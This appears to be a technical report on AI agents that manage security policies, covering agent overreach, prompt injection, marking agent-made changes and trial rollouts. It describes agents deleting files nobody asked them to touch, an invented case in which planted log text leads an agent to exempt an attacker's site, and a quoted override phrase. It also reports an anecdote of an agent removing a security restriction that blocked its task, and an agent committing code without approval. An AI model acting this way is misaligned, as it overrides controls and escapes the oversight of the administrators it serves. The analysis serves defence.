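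*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes unrequested actions from unrequested access to data. In its examples, a personal assistant might call an airport without being asked, or read bank records to help with a travel budget. In DLP work, unrequested access could mean opening the saved copies of flagged files when the administrator only wanted a count of the alerts. The agent would change no settings, but it would read confidential material that the task didn't require.

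The best measurements of this behaviour come from tests of coding agents. In one test in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four products received the same harmless request to tidy up a folder, and three destroyed a file called `.env.old`. Files with names like this often hold old settings and passwords. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports figures, apparently from the same project, covering 500 scenarios, six underlying models and about 7,500 runs. Products that let the agent act freely took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

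Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. Adding "diagnose only, change nothing" to a request therefore takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. The survey attributes the difference to the agent matching the declared limits instead of working out the boundaries of the task, so it may do worse wherever the administrator forgot to write a limit down.

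Those boundaries are harder to infer in security administration than in a folder of code. A programmer who sees a "permission denied" error usually wants to get rid of it, but in security administration the error may mean that a control is working as intended. An agent that treats every such error as a fault will tend to remove controls.

### Planted instructions

An administrator asks an agent to reduce false alarms from a DLP rule that warns about uploads. The agent reads the event log, which includes the web addresses that employees visited. One address contains the words `approved-by-security-exclude-from-dlp`, because an attacker lured an employee to that page. The agent adds the attacker's site to the rule's exceptions, and uploads to it no longer trigger a warning. This example is also invented, but it requires only an agent that can edit the rule and a log that records full addresses.

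The planted words in this case look more like a note than a command, so software that scans for phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions" could easily miss them.

Attackers can also get in through help-desk tickets. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Etay Maor of Cato Networks demonstrated an attack at the RSAC 2026 security conference that combined Atlassian's MCP server with its help-desk product, Jira Service Management. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

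Success rates for injection attacks depend on what researchers count as success. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats and benchmarks, lists WASP, a test for web agents that reports separate rates for attacks that get partway and attacks that reach the attacker's goal. The survey summarises the lesson as "security by incompetence", meaning an agent may start to follow planted instructions and then fail to carry them out.

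A web agent that starts following planted instructions may still not complete the attacker's plan, because the plan may take a long series of clicks and forms and the agent can fail at any of them. An administrative agent gives a company much less of this accidental protection, since opening a server to another group may take one call to a policy tool. For an agent that can change access settings, the rate at which it begins to follow planted instructions is therefore probably more relevant than the rate at which it completes the attacker's plan. More capable models would also reduce the protection, unless they became better at refusing the instructions.

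### Too strict and too lax

People usually notice an overly strict setting quickly because it stops them working. If an agent requires disk encryption in a department whose browsers lack the extension that reports it, staff can't sign in and soon call the help desk. The damage can still be serious, especially if the policy also locks out the administrators who would have to reverse it. But a strict setting can go unnoticed for months if it affects something rarely used, such as an annual tax filing process or an emergency account.

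An overly lax setting gives nobody a reason to complain. An employee whose upload goes through doesn't know that a rule should have stopped it, and a DLP rule records no event for an upload it doesn't match. The company may learn of the gap from an audit or a leak. Even people looking for the gap can miss it. In a user study by Vatsa and colleagues, participants reviewing policy changes got the hardest part right 39% of the time when they read the original code, and 93% of the time when they used a tool that described the allowed requests in a readable form.

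An agent that drops a condition from a rule can expose data or block legitimate work, depending on the rule. If it drops "for their own team" from a rule that allows access, managers can read every team's records. If it drops "to personal accounts" from a rule that blocks uploads, employees can't save files to the company's own storage. The harm also depends on how the product handles errors. In Firefox, an agent that adds one invalid pattern to a working DLP rule turns off the whole rule.

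Both kinds of harm appear in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025), in which Google's Gemini models had to derive general access rules from a table of who could use what. With one prompt, Gemini Pro's accuracy fell from 0.96 on a table of 500 entries to 0.64 on one of 4,000. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, its precision on the larger table was 0.23, meaning that over three quarters of the access its rules granted wasn't allowed by the table. Gemini Flash, a smaller model, had a recall of 0.12 on a table of 3,000 entries, so its rules would have denied people 88% of the access they were supposed to have.

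Most of the other evidence points towards lax settings. In Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's experiment, the missing refusals and conditions all made rules more permissive than the statements they were based on. *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which models wrote AWS policies from a plain prompt without examples. The policies tended to allow too much, largely because the prompts were imprecise.

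People make this mistake too. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined the permissions developers wrote for serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. In 184 of the applications (23.3%), at least one permission contained a wildcard, a symbol that covers a range of operations. Only 52 (6.6%) followed the recommended practice of writing a separate policy for each function.

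One likely reason permissions end up too broad is that developers get an error message when a permission is too narrow but not when it is wider than necessary. An agent works with the same feedback, so it tries something broader when a call is rejected but gets no error that would lead it to narrow a permission.

### A narrow exception and a wide gap

Google's example of the sales team that gets a warning with every paste into the customer database shows how this can happen in practice. Suppose the rule produces 400 warnings a week, and 390 of them come from sales staff pasting into that database. Of the other ten, six come from sales staff pasting customer data into other sites, one of which has "crm" in its address, and four come from other departments. An administrator asks an agent to stop the false alarms. It could write any of these exceptions (the figures are invented):

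| Exception | Warnings left per week | What the rule no longer checks |
|---|---|---|
| The site is exactly `crm.example.com` | 10 | Pastes into the customer database |
| The address contains `crm` | 9 | Pastes into any site with those letters in its address |
| The user belongs to the sales group | 4 | Everything the sales team pastes, on any site |

The first exception does what the administrator wanted. The second lets an outsider evade the rule by registering a web address that contains "crm". The third exempts the people who probably handle the most customer data, even when they paste it into personal email. All three cut the warnings by more than 97%, and the widest exception cut them most, so an administrator who judges the change by the drop in warnings will misjudge it.

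A better request also specifies what has to keep working, for example "pasting a customer record into personal webmail must still trigger a warning". The agent then has a reason to reject the sales-group exception, and the administrator has something specific to check. The chance of catching a mistake also depends on the product. An agent on Google's Chrome server can't edit an existing rule, so a person has to apply its suggestion and may notice that it covers a whole department. NetBird's tool edits policies directly and doesn't itself require a person to review the change.

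### The chief executive's agent

According to VentureBeat, George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, described an AI agent that changed a security policy at a Fortune 50 company. The agent, which belonged to that company's chief executive, was trying to fix a problem but lacked the permissions, so it removed the restriction itself. Nobody had hacked it, every identity check passed, and the company discovered the change by accident. RSAC's *The Crash Test is Over* (2026), the listing for Kurtz's keynote on 24 March 2026, says he would reveal "three critical failures happening now".

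SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) covered the same keynote but told the story differently. In its version, a company gave an agent its security policy and the agent rewrote the policy to get around the guardrails. It doesn't mention a chief executive or a problem to fix. The two versions may describe different kinds of policy. The other version suggests a restriction that software enforces, while SiliconANGLE's could refer to a document of rules that the agent was supposed to follow. Rewriting a document might change nothing that the company's systems enforce.

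Neither report names the company, the agent product or the setting that changed. They are good evidence that Kurtz told such a story, but they don't independently confirm that it happened. He also has a commercial interest in it, because CrowdStrike sells software that monitors agents. *CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks all shipped agentic SOC tools* (2026) reports that he presented "AI Detection and Response" as the next major category of security product. An AI-generated review on Conference Intel (2026) describes his anecdotes as stories customers had told him at Davos, which would make the press reports third-hand.

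The story is at least technically plausible. An agent without permission to fix a problem could remove the restriction that stopped it, because anyone who can edit an access policy effectively holds every permission that the policy withholds. If a network policy keeps a user away from a server and the user's agent can edit that policy, the agent needs only one call to open access to the server. VentureBeat advises companies to find every agent that can write to security policies and flag those that can change the controls on their own behaviour, which is sound advice whether or not the story is true.

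Without logs or the original request, it's also impossible to tell which kind of failure this was. The press accounts suggest that the agent exceeded its task. But if the chief executive typed "fix whatever is blocking this", the agent may have done roughly what it was asked to do, and the fault would lie with a vague instruction and an account that could edit policies.

VentureBeat reports a second story from Kurtz, about 100 agents working in the messaging service Slack at another Fortune 50 company. One agent found a defect in some code and another committed a fix without human approval. The team found out afterwards. The report doesn't say the fix was wrong, so the story is about the lack of human approval more than a damaging change. The evidence for it has the same weaknesses as the evidence for the first story.

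In September Kurtz discussed a much better-known event, the compromise of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. CRN's *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the company was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense". The incident is evidence that agents can go far beyond an assigned task. But it was a break-in at another company, so it provides little evidence of how often an agent with legitimate administrator access damages the settings it manages.

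### Agents and automation scripts

Administrators have automated their work for decades, and some regard an agent as just another script. This is largely true. An agent often uses the same programming interface and credentials as a script, and a script with the wrong group name can lock out a company as fast as an agent can. Scripts also run with excessive permissions, as the wildcard permissions in serverless applications suggest. Trial runs, logs and limits on credentials are useful for both.

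A colleague can read a script before it runs, see which policies it will change and question any of them. Before an agent starts, a reviewer can read only the request and the list of available tools, and neither shows which policies the agent will change.

Untrusted text can also steer an agent, and this is harder to prevent than the similar weakness in scripts. If a script copies a file name straight into a database command, an attacker can hide a command in the file name. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the file name separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. There is no equally reliable way to stop a language model from treating data as instructions.

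An agent may also respond differently to the same request, whereas a script given the same input in the same circumstances normally makes the same change. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran Claude at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimises randomness, and still warn that repeated runs on one statement can yield different rules. Jameeka Green Aaron, the chief information security officer of the mental-health company Headspace, told an RSAC panel, "In every implementation of AI that I've built, the guardrails have failed," and added that AI "is not deterministic", according to IT Brew's *Agentic risks take center stage at RSAC* (2026). Her remark is testimony rather than measurement, but a request that produced a good rule for one department may still produce a different rule for the next.

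These differences affect how an agent makes a change, but a saved DLP rule works the same way whoever or whatever wrote it. A company can therefore recover much of a script's predictability by having the agent only draft a script or rule, which a person reads before anything runs. Planted text could still influence the draft, but the reviewer would have a chance to catch the problem before the change takes effect.

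## Marking changes that an agent made

An administrator who opens a DLP rule sees its name, condition and action, but usually can't tell whether a colleague or an agent wrote it. A mark is information attached to the setting itself that shows an agent created or changed it. A log entry can hold the same facts, but it is stored in another system, where people rarely look until they suspect a problem.

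A mark also disappears when its setting is deleted. If an agent deletes an access policy, as NetBird's tools allow, only a log can show what happened.

### Google's robot emoji

When an agent creates a DLP rule through Google's Chrome server, the server adds a robot emoji and a space to the start of the name, so "Card numbers in uploads" becomes "🤖 Card numbers in uploads". Google says the prefix makes these rules easy to distinguish from human-created ones in the Admin console. The tool adds the prefix automatically, so the mark doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

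This design is easy to implement because it needs no new field in the product, and anyone who looks at the list of rules will see the prefix. But if three administrators use agents, all their agents' rules get the same prefix, and nothing in the name identifies the administrator, the agent or the session.

The emoji shows that a rule came through Google's server, but not necessarily that a model wrote it. Google suggests using the server as the backend for a company's own admin dashboard, and if a person filled in every value on such a dashboard, the rule would presumably still get the emoji. An agent could also create a rule without the emoji by writing and running a script that calls Google's programming interface directly.

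The prefix also seems to cover only some of the server's changes. In the tool descriptions at Glama, only `create_chrome_dlp_rule` promises it:

| What the agent does | Name parameter? | Does the tool description promise the emoji? |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a single DLP rule | Yes | Yes |
| Creates the "starter pack" of three rules | No, the tool supplies the rules | No, though Google's launch post promises it for "every rule" |
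| Creates a detector | Yes | No |
| Turns on a connector | No | No |
| Force-installs the Secure Enterprise Browser extension | No | No |
| Turns Security Insights on or off | No | No |

A tool description doesn't cover everything the code does, so Google may add marks that it hasn't documented. An administrator can check by having an agent create a test detector and looking at its name in the console.

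The last row is important because the tool can disable Security Insights, which reports on content transfers and website visits, for the whole company. An unmarked detector can also mislead people. If an administrator writes a rule by hand that uses an agent's detector, the rule has an ordinary name even though the agent decided what counts as a card number.

### WriteGuard's labels

Cloudflare's agents work through employees' accounts, so other applications would normally show an agent's comment as the employee's. WriteGuard, the control layer, therefore adds attribution text to the content an agent writes.

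For each tool, someone at Cloudflare specifies which field gets the label and which text formats the application accepts. In an example from Roe-Meschke and Johnson, an email tool takes the label in the message body, as plain text or HTML. When an agent comments on a proposed code change in GitLab, WriteGuard adds the label to the comment and then runs the tool that posts it. WriteGuard combines the employee's identity with details of the MCP client and session, so it can identify whose agent made a change.

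Cloudflare points out in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* that an end user can't bypass WriteGuard, because it runs at the server. A label that the client adds would be weaker.

However, the label needs a text field. Closing a ticket changes only its status, which has no room for a label. WriteGuard's labels may therefore not cover the mass closing of tickets that Roe-Meschke and Johnson use to introduce it, unless WriteGuard also posts a comment on each ticket. Many security settings have the same problem, such as a disk-encryption requirement that can only be on or off.

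DLP rules on Google's server have room for a label, because the creation tool accepts an optional description that could hold the administrator's name, the client and the session. The label would have to stay out of the custom message field, which employees see when a rule stops them. Cloudflare hasn't published a version of WriteGuard for security settings. According to its sign-up page, WriteGuard is in closed beta, and one aim of the beta is to learn which applications need their own label formats.

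### Metadata, tags and author lines

Some systems already record who or what changed a setting. Kubernetes, which runs applications across groups of machines, keeps a list called `managedFields` on its objects, showing which program set each field and when. These objects include the network policies that control which applications can connect. If an agent's program creates a network policy and an administrator later changes the port with a command-line tool, the list links the port to that tool and the other fields to the agent's program. The list identifies programs, not people, and each program supplies its own name.

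Tags are a simpler way to mark an agent's changes. Amazon Web Services lets customers attach key-value pairs such as `agent-session = 4821` to many resources, including security groups, which control network traffic. A company could have its MCP server add such a tag to everything an agent creates. But anyone with permission to edit tags could add, change or remove it.

Companies that keep their security policies as text files often store them in Git, a version-control system. Each saved change, or commit, has an author line, and its message can end with a `Co-authored-by` line for another contributor. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can add this line to their commits. Git can also show which commit last changed each line of a file, so a reviewer can trace each condition in a policy to an agent or a colleague. Git's history is partly a log, but it is stored with the files. An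 administrator who opens the live policy in the product's console doesn't see it.

Four tests help to compare these designs: a mark should cover every kind of change, survive later edits, be writable only by the system, and be searchable.

| Design | Covers all changes? | Survives later edits? | Only the system can write it? | Searchable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot emoji | No, one tool promises it | Until someone renames the rule | No, a person can type it | By name, but not by session |
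| WriteGuard label | No, it needs a text field | Until someone edits that text | No, a person can type similar text | Depends on the application |
| Kubernetes `managedFields` | Creation and edits, not deletion | Yes, for each field, unless someone clears the list | Partly, as the program supplies its own name | After exporting the objects |
| AWS tags | Only resources that accept tags, not deletion | Until someone changes the tag | No, for tags that customers define | Yes |
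| Git author lines | Yes, for changes made through Git | Yes, in the history | No, the author's software supplies the name | Yes |

None of the five fully passes the third test. In Google's instructions for creating a DLP rule, the administrator types a name and an optional description, and nothing suggests that Google reserves the emoji for agents. An employee could probably add it by hand to blame an agent for a bad rule. It's more likely that an administrator tidying up the names would remove it, perhaps without knowing what it means. A mark that anyone can add or remove is still useful for finding changes, but it can't prove who made them.

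Git works best overall, but only if all changes go through it. If administrators can also edit the policy in the console, the files will no longer match the live settings, and the author lines will describe a version that is not in use.

### Mixed authorship

These designs work best when one agent creates a setting and nobody changes it afterward. But people and agents often edit the same setting, and a single "made by AI" label can't describe the result.

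**A person edits an agent's rule.** This is routine on Google's server, where a person has to enable any blocking rule. Suppose an administrator enables the rule in March and replaces its condition in June. The emoji is still there, even though the agent didn't write the new condition. A useful mark would keep the agent as creator, show the administrator as last editor and drop any approval given to the old condition.

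When an agent edits a rule that a person wrote, a mark added only when the rule was created doesn't show the change, so a colleague may trust the rule because they remember who wrote it. Microsoft says its agent for conditional access policies in Entra, the company's identity service, changes an existing policy only after an administrator explicitly approves the suggestion. That approval is a natural point at which to record both the agent and the approver.

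A product's ordinary "modified by" field might not show that an agent made a change. In documentation from December 2025, Microsoft notes that the agent "currently runs as the user who enables it", so the field would probably name that user even if someone else approved the change. This could easily happen, because Microsoft assigns configuring the agent and using it to different administrator roles. The agent can also start by itself every 24 hours, so a mark should show whether a person or a schedule started the session.

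Microsoft's agent can also suggest merging two policies if they differ by no more than two conditions or controls. If a different administrator wrote each policy, naming either one as the creator of the merged policy would be misleading, so the mark should link to both originals.

In Google's sales-team example, the administrator has to copy the agent's narrower condition into the console, and the product records an ordinary human edit. The server can't detect that an agent wrote the condition, because the administrator pastes it in. The administrator should be recorded as the editor, since they chose to make the change, but a note in the description could identify the session that produced the condition. Without that note, a colleague who finds the same mistake in three rules may not realise that they share a source.

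**An agent changes a setting with no name.** A switch that turns on a connector for one department, for example, has no name to prefix and may have no description either. The best solution is for the vendor to store the last editor and session with the setting and display them beside the switch. Until then, a company can keep its own register, with an entry for each combination of department and setting. The register works like a separate log unless the company's own dashboard shows each entry next to its setting.

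| Case | Creator | Last editor | Approver | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person edits an agent's rule | The agent and the administrator it acted for | The person | Whoever approved the edited version | The one that created the rule |
| An agent edits a person's rule | The person | The agent and the administrator it acted for | Whoever accepted the edit | The one that made the edit |
| A person pastes in an agent's condition | The rule's original author | The person | A reviewer, if there was one | The one that wrote the condition, if the person notes it |
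| An agent changes a setting with no name | Whoever first configured it | The agent and the administrator it acted for | Whoever approved the change | The one that made the change |

The session identifier is the easiest of these to lose, because MCP no longer supplies one and the client or gateway has to. Without it, a mark can narrow a search to one administrator's agents but can't distinguish between three sessions that the administrator is running at once.

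### What marks are useful for, and how they mislead

Marks save the most time when something has already gone wrong. If employees suddenly can't upload files and one of the active rules has a robot in its name, that rule is a reasonable place to start looking. A session identifier makes clean-up easier, because the administrator can find everything a faulty session created and leave the same person's manual work alone. Administrators can also use marks to build a review queue, such as a weekly list of rules that an agent created or edited and nobody has approved since. Roe-Meschke and Johnson add that labels help people and other agents interpret a change even when nothing is wrong.

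The main risk is that an administrator who knows about Google's emoji may assume that people made everything without it, including detectors, connectors and pasted conditions. In a hypothetical company with 60 DLP rules, 20 have the emoji. People have since rewritten the conditions in five of those, and an administrator has pasted conditions from an agent into six of the other 40. An agent therefore wrote the conditions in 21 rules. A search for the emoji finds 15 of them and misses six, and a quarter of its results have conditions that people wrote.

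Better record-keeping can reduce these errors, but it can't control how reviewers respond to a mark. Some may approve a rule too readily because it isn't marked as an agent's work, while others may reject a good one because it is. How strongly such marks affect security reviewers is an open question. Reviewers may be tempted to rely on them because policy code is hard to review, as the user study by Vatsa and colleagues showed. A company can limit the effect by using marks to decide which settings people review first, then having reviewers judge each rule's condition and its scope before they see who or what wrote the rule.

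## Testing a change before it is enforced

A reviewer can't tell from a rule's condition how many of the company's real uploads it will match or whose sign-ins it will stop, so many security products let an administrator save a rule without running it, or run it with a weaker effect, before it blocks anyone. These trials are especially useful for rules that an agent wrote, because a generated rule can compile and still lack a condition it needs.

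### The states of a rule

A draft is a proposal that the product doesn't apply, such as a rule written in a ticket. An inactive rule exists in the product but doesn't run. A report-only rule runs on real activity and records what it would have done. A warning rule interrupts people but lets them continue, and an enforced rule blocks them. Promoting a rule means moving it from draft, inactive or report-only to enforced, for a pilot group or for everyone.

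| State | Effect on users | What an administrator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | None | Whether colleagues agree with the condition and scope |
| Inactive | None | Whether the product accepts the rule as valid |
| Report-only | Usually none | Which real uploads or sign-ins the rule would affect |
| Warning | A message that people can dismiss | How often people go ahead anyway, and what they complain about |
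| Enforced for a pilot group | Blocks some people | Whether the block works, and which tasks it stops |
| Enforced for all | Blocks anyone who meets the condition | Rare cases that the pilot group didn't include |

Few products have all six. Microsoft's conditional access policies can be off, report-only or on, with no warning state. A Chrome DLP rule has a status (active or inactive) and a separate action (block, warn or audit), so an active rule with the audit action is equivalent to report-only. In both products, administrators can run a pilot without a special state by limiting an enforced rule to one group or organisational unit.

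Google's *Use Chrome Enterprise Premium to integrate DLP with Chrome* recommends the inactive state for reviewing a rule and sharing it with team members. But an administrator who switches a rule straight from inactive to blocking has no evidence of how it treats real uploads. Google's *Protect Chrome users with Chrome Enterprise Premium* suggests logging events first to assess the impact of new rules. An agent can create two rules with the same condition, an active one that only audits and an inactive one that blocks. The administrator can then read the first rule's log before enabling the second.

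Drafts can also limit the damage from mistakes. According to a notice reproduced in *Microsoft Entra ID*, a fault in Microsoft's Baseline Security Mode created policies without explicit action by an administrator. Some appeared under the name of whoever had signed in to the feature's page. Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything, because the policies were disabled drafts. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that creates unwanted policies would also do little harm if it could only create drafts.

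### Google's ban on active blocking rules

An agent using Google's Chrome server can save a blocking rule only as inactive, but it can make warning and audit rules active from the start. According to the tool description at Glama, Google imposes this limit "for safety reasons".

Google's launch post tells customers that they "must manually review and enable rules in the Admin Console" to prevent accidental data loss. Read literally, this applies to every rule, but the tool enforces it only for blocking rules. Rules are active by default, and an active warning or audit rule takes effect without anyone opening the console. If an administrator asks for "a test rule that warns about card numbers" and the model doesn't specify a state, employees will start to see the warning.

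Some audit rules also do more than log. For rules triggered by a visit to a web address, the tool lets an agent choose either the warn or the audit action and also add a watermark, hide matching text on the page, or block screenshots and screen sharing. Google says the content of pages with screenshots blocked appears blacked out in Windows screenshots and is missing from Mac ones. The ban on active blocking rules therefore wouldn't prevent an agent from creating an active audit rule that stops a support team from sharing its screen.

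The description of the "starter pack" tool doesn't specify whether its three rules are active, so an administrator should assume they are until the console shows otherwise.

The default also affects requests to block. If the model submits a blocking rule without specifying its state, the default makes the rule active and the server should reject the call. The model can then retry with either an inactive blocking rule or an active warning, neither of which the administrator asked for. An inactive rule does nothing until someone enables it, while a warning reaches employees straight away. The administrator can avoid leaving this choice to the model by naming a fallback in the request, for example "if you can't block, save the rule as inactive".

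### Microsoft's phased rollout

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent looks for users and applications that a company's sign-in policies don't cover, then suggests new policies or changes to existing ones. Microsoft says all new policies the agent suggests start in report-only mode.

A setting determines whether the agent can create even a report-only policy by itself. Prakash (2025) announced in *What's New in AI for Security from Microsoft Entra?* that the agent could do so automatically and that customers with stricter change management could turn this off. In Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, however, the default is that the agent can't create any policy until an administrator allows it. Microsoft's overview of the agent still gives the earlier default, so a company should check its own setting.

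The agent's own identity in Entra has ten read permissions and one other, `Policy.Create.ConditionalAccessRO`, whose last two letters probably stand for "report-only". If so, this limit is stronger than Google's, because it applies to the credential and would still hold if another program obtained it. The limit on a new policy's starting state applies to this agent, not to Entra as a whole. One of Microsoft's scripting examples for administrators creates a conditional access policy with the state `enabled`. An agent that a company builds itself could do the same if it had the wider permission that this command needs.

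Once a report-only policy exists, the agent can propose a plan for enforcing it in stages. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* sets out how this works:

1. The agent or an administrator picks a report-only policy that applies to all users. A person may have written the policy.
2. The agent sorts groups of users into five phases, so the company needs at least five groups. It uses groups that appear, or used to appear, in conditional access policies, and considers each group's size, its level of activity and how often existing policies have blocked its members. Small groups with little expected disruption go first.
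3. An administrator reviews the plan, edits the groups if necessary and starts the rollout.
4. The agent makes a copy of the policy that covers only the groups in the first phase. The original stays in report-only mode and continues to cover everyone.
5. The administrator moves to the next phase, which adds more groups to the copy, or rolls back to the previous one. The administrator can also mark the rollout as complete, which applies the copy to all groups at once.

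Keeping the original policy is a good design because it still records what would happen to people the rollout hasn't reached, and the administrator can compare its predictions for the first groups with what actually happened to them.

The agent monitors each phase and recommends whether to continue, but the administrator decides. Microsoft described an earlier version in which an administrator could let the agent advance the phases on a schedule, but the current instructions do not include this option. In January 2026 Microsoft also added "deployment" to the list of things administrators control (*Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, 2026).

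Microsoft is inconsistent about whether the copied policy is enforced from the start. In its instructions for starting a rollout, it writes that the agent creates the new policy in report-only mode, but elsewhere on the same page it writes that the policy is "turned on" for the first groups. *Optimize Conditional Access Agent in Entra to Fix Security Blind Spots* quotes the product's interface text, which describes a new policy "in an enabled state". It is therefore safer to assume that the policy is enforced from the first phase and that the Start button will affect real sign-ins.

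A rollout pauses if the new policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins during any phase. The policy then returns to report-only mode, and the administrator gets a report on why the sign-ins failed. Changing the policy's grant controls (what it requires of a user, such as a compliant device) cancels the rollout. This makes sense because results from the earlier phases are weak evidence of how a policy with different requirements would work.

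The 10% threshold can catch a policy that disrupts a whole department but miss one that locks out a small group. Suppose a phase has 5,000 sign-ins, and 100 of them come from field engineers whose tablets can't meet the new requirement. The policy blocks all 100, which is 2% of the total, so the rollout continues. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the percentage covers only the newly added groups. If it covers everyone the policy has reached so far, successful sign-ins from earlier phases would lower the failure percentage further.

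The threshold also can't detect a policy that is too lax. If the agent mistakenly excluded all contractors, the policy would block fewer people and the rollout would look more successful.

### How many matches are right

A DLP rule that looks accurate can still be wrong most of the time, because most uploads are harmless. Suppose a company has 10,000 uploads a day, of which 50 contain card numbers. A detector finds 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950. (The figures are invented.)

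| | Contains card numbers | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matches | 45 | 99.5 | 144.5 |
| Rule doesn't match | 5 | 9,850.5 | 9,855.5 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The rule makes 45 correct matches and about 100 wrong ones each day, so about 31% of its matches (45 ÷ 144.5) are correct. If the administrator switches the rule to blocking, more than two thirds of the people it stops will have done nothing wrong.

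This share depends heavily on where the rule runs. With the same detector, about 83% of matches would be correct in a payments team where 500 of every 10,000 uploads contain card numbers, but only about 4% would be correct in a design team where five of every 10,000 do. A pilot in the payments team, an obvious place to test a rule about card numbers, would therefore make the rule look far more accurate than it would be elsewhere.

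Reducing wrong matches helps more here than finding the last few leaks. The pattern in the earlier example didn't test the check digit at the end of a card number. A random run of digits passes that test only one time in ten. If all the wrong matches are random runs, adding the test would reduce them from about 100 a day to about 10 without losing any real card numbers, and about 82% of the matches would be right.

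An administrator can also require a minimum number of matches in a file. In Google's example, a rule warns only about downloads with more than 30 email addresses. A minimum reduces false matches but can miss real leaks. For example, a similar minimum for card numbers would let through a file containing only one.

### What a clean test proves

If an administrator checks 300 harmless uploads and the rule flagged none of them, the result is still compatible with the rule wrongly flagging as many as 1% of harmless uploads.

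If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no wrong match in *n* independent harmless uploads is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this bound the rule of three. With *n* = 300, the bound is 1%, so a rule with a 1% rate of wrong matches would pass this test about one time in twenty.

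| Harmless uploads tested, none flagged | Rate of wrong matches still possible | Wrong matches a day among 9,950 harmless uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

The table gives upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But a company that can tolerate ten wrongly blocked uploads a day needs about 3,000 clean results before it can be reasonably confident of staying within that number.

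The formula assumes that the uploads are independent and drawn at random from the traffic the rule will apply to. Three hundred uploads of the same weekly delivery list are closer to one test than to 300. A sample from early in the month may contain none of the invoices that the finance team sends at the end. Microsoft's rollout has the same problem because it starts with the groups that the agent expects to have the least trouble, so a first phase without complaints is weak evidence about how the fifth phase will go.

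The administrator also has to know how many uploads the rule scanned. A DLP rule logs only its matches, so an empty log could mean that the rule made no mistakes or that it never ran, perhaps because nobody had turned on the connector for that department. An agent that relies on the log alone may report "no false positives" for a rule that doesn't work.

### Is report-only harmless?

Testing a rule in report-only mode has drawbacks for the company, though few for the people whose activity the rule checks. Administrators often overlook these drawbacks because report-only mode doesn't stop anyone from working.

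The clearest drawback of a trial is that it delays protection. In the illustration, 1,000 uploads with card numbers leave the company during a trial of 20 working days. A blocking rule would have stopped 900 of them, but also about 2,000 harmless uploads. Which outcome is worse depends on the company. One reasonable compromise is to block from the first day in the payments team, where most matches are right, and run the rule in report-only mode everywhere else. Another is to warn users, which will stop some accidental uploads of card data. Google logs when a user proceeds after a warning, but this doesn't prove that the rule was wrong, because the user may have been in a hurry.

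The detector in the illustration also misses five leaks a day, or 100 over the trial. Report-only mode is good for finding wrong matches but bad for finding leaks like these, because even an administrator who reads every log entry will see none of them. Some misses come from a poor pattern and others from limits in the product. In a large export, card numbers beyond Chrome's 10 MB scanning limit may get through. Chrome's rules also can't read a photograph or scan of a card unless an administrator has turned on optical character recognition, which converts images to text.

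The log can also become sensitive. If the agent turned on the option to save the content that triggered the rule, the trial would collect 900 uploads containing card numbers, plus about 2,000 harmless ones that may include private documents. The administrator needs some of this content to judge which matches are right, but saving it would create a new collection of the card numbers the company wants to keep from spreading.

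Report-only mode can also affect users directly. Microsoft warns in its documentation that a report-only policy requiring a compliant device can repeatedly prompt people on macOS, iOS and Android to select a device certificate until the device is compliant. This happens because Entra identifies devices on these systems by a certificate that the user has to select in the browser, as Microsoft explains elsewhere. However, an older post at petervanderwoude.nl describes a test on a Samsung phone, an iPad and an iPhone that produced no prompts. Microsoft advises excluding these platforms from the report-only policy to avoid the prompts, but the trial then provides no information about Macs and phones, which may be the devices most likely to fail.

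Some results are also hard to interpret. In report-only mode, Entra doesn't ask people to complete multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. If a policy would have required it, the log shows "User action required". That label covers both people who could have entered the code and people who have no phone registered and couldn't have signed in, so the administrator has to check who has a registered method before enforcing the policy. Microsoft also excludes policies that cover "User Actions", such as registering a device, from report-only mode, so administrators need another way to test them.

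The people a policy covers can change after the trial. Microsoft's *Deploy passkey adoption campaigns with the Conditional Access Optimization Agent (Preview)* describes a preview feature in which the agent helps administrators move people to passkeys, a type of phishing-resistant sign-in. The agent reminds people to update their devices and register a passkey. When a person is ready and a grace period has passed, the agent adds them to a group whose policy requires phishing-resistant sign-in. The policy starts in report-only mode, but if an administrator turns it on during the campaign, people added later would apparently go straight to enforcement without a trial of their own. This is one good reason to exclude emergency accounts from the campaign, as Microsoft recommends.

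Finally, an audit rule can't show whether blocking will work. For file uploads and pasted text, Google says a block's effect depends on separate connector settings that delay the upload or text entry. A rule could therefore identify every card number during the trial and still fail to stop the uploads once it is switched to blocking. A small pilot with blocking turned on would reveal the failure within minutes.

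### Seeded data, simulation and time limits

To find missed leaks, an administrator can upload files that should trigger the rule and count how many it catches. The files should contain invented card numbers with valid check digits, never real ones. They should also vary in the ways that real files do:

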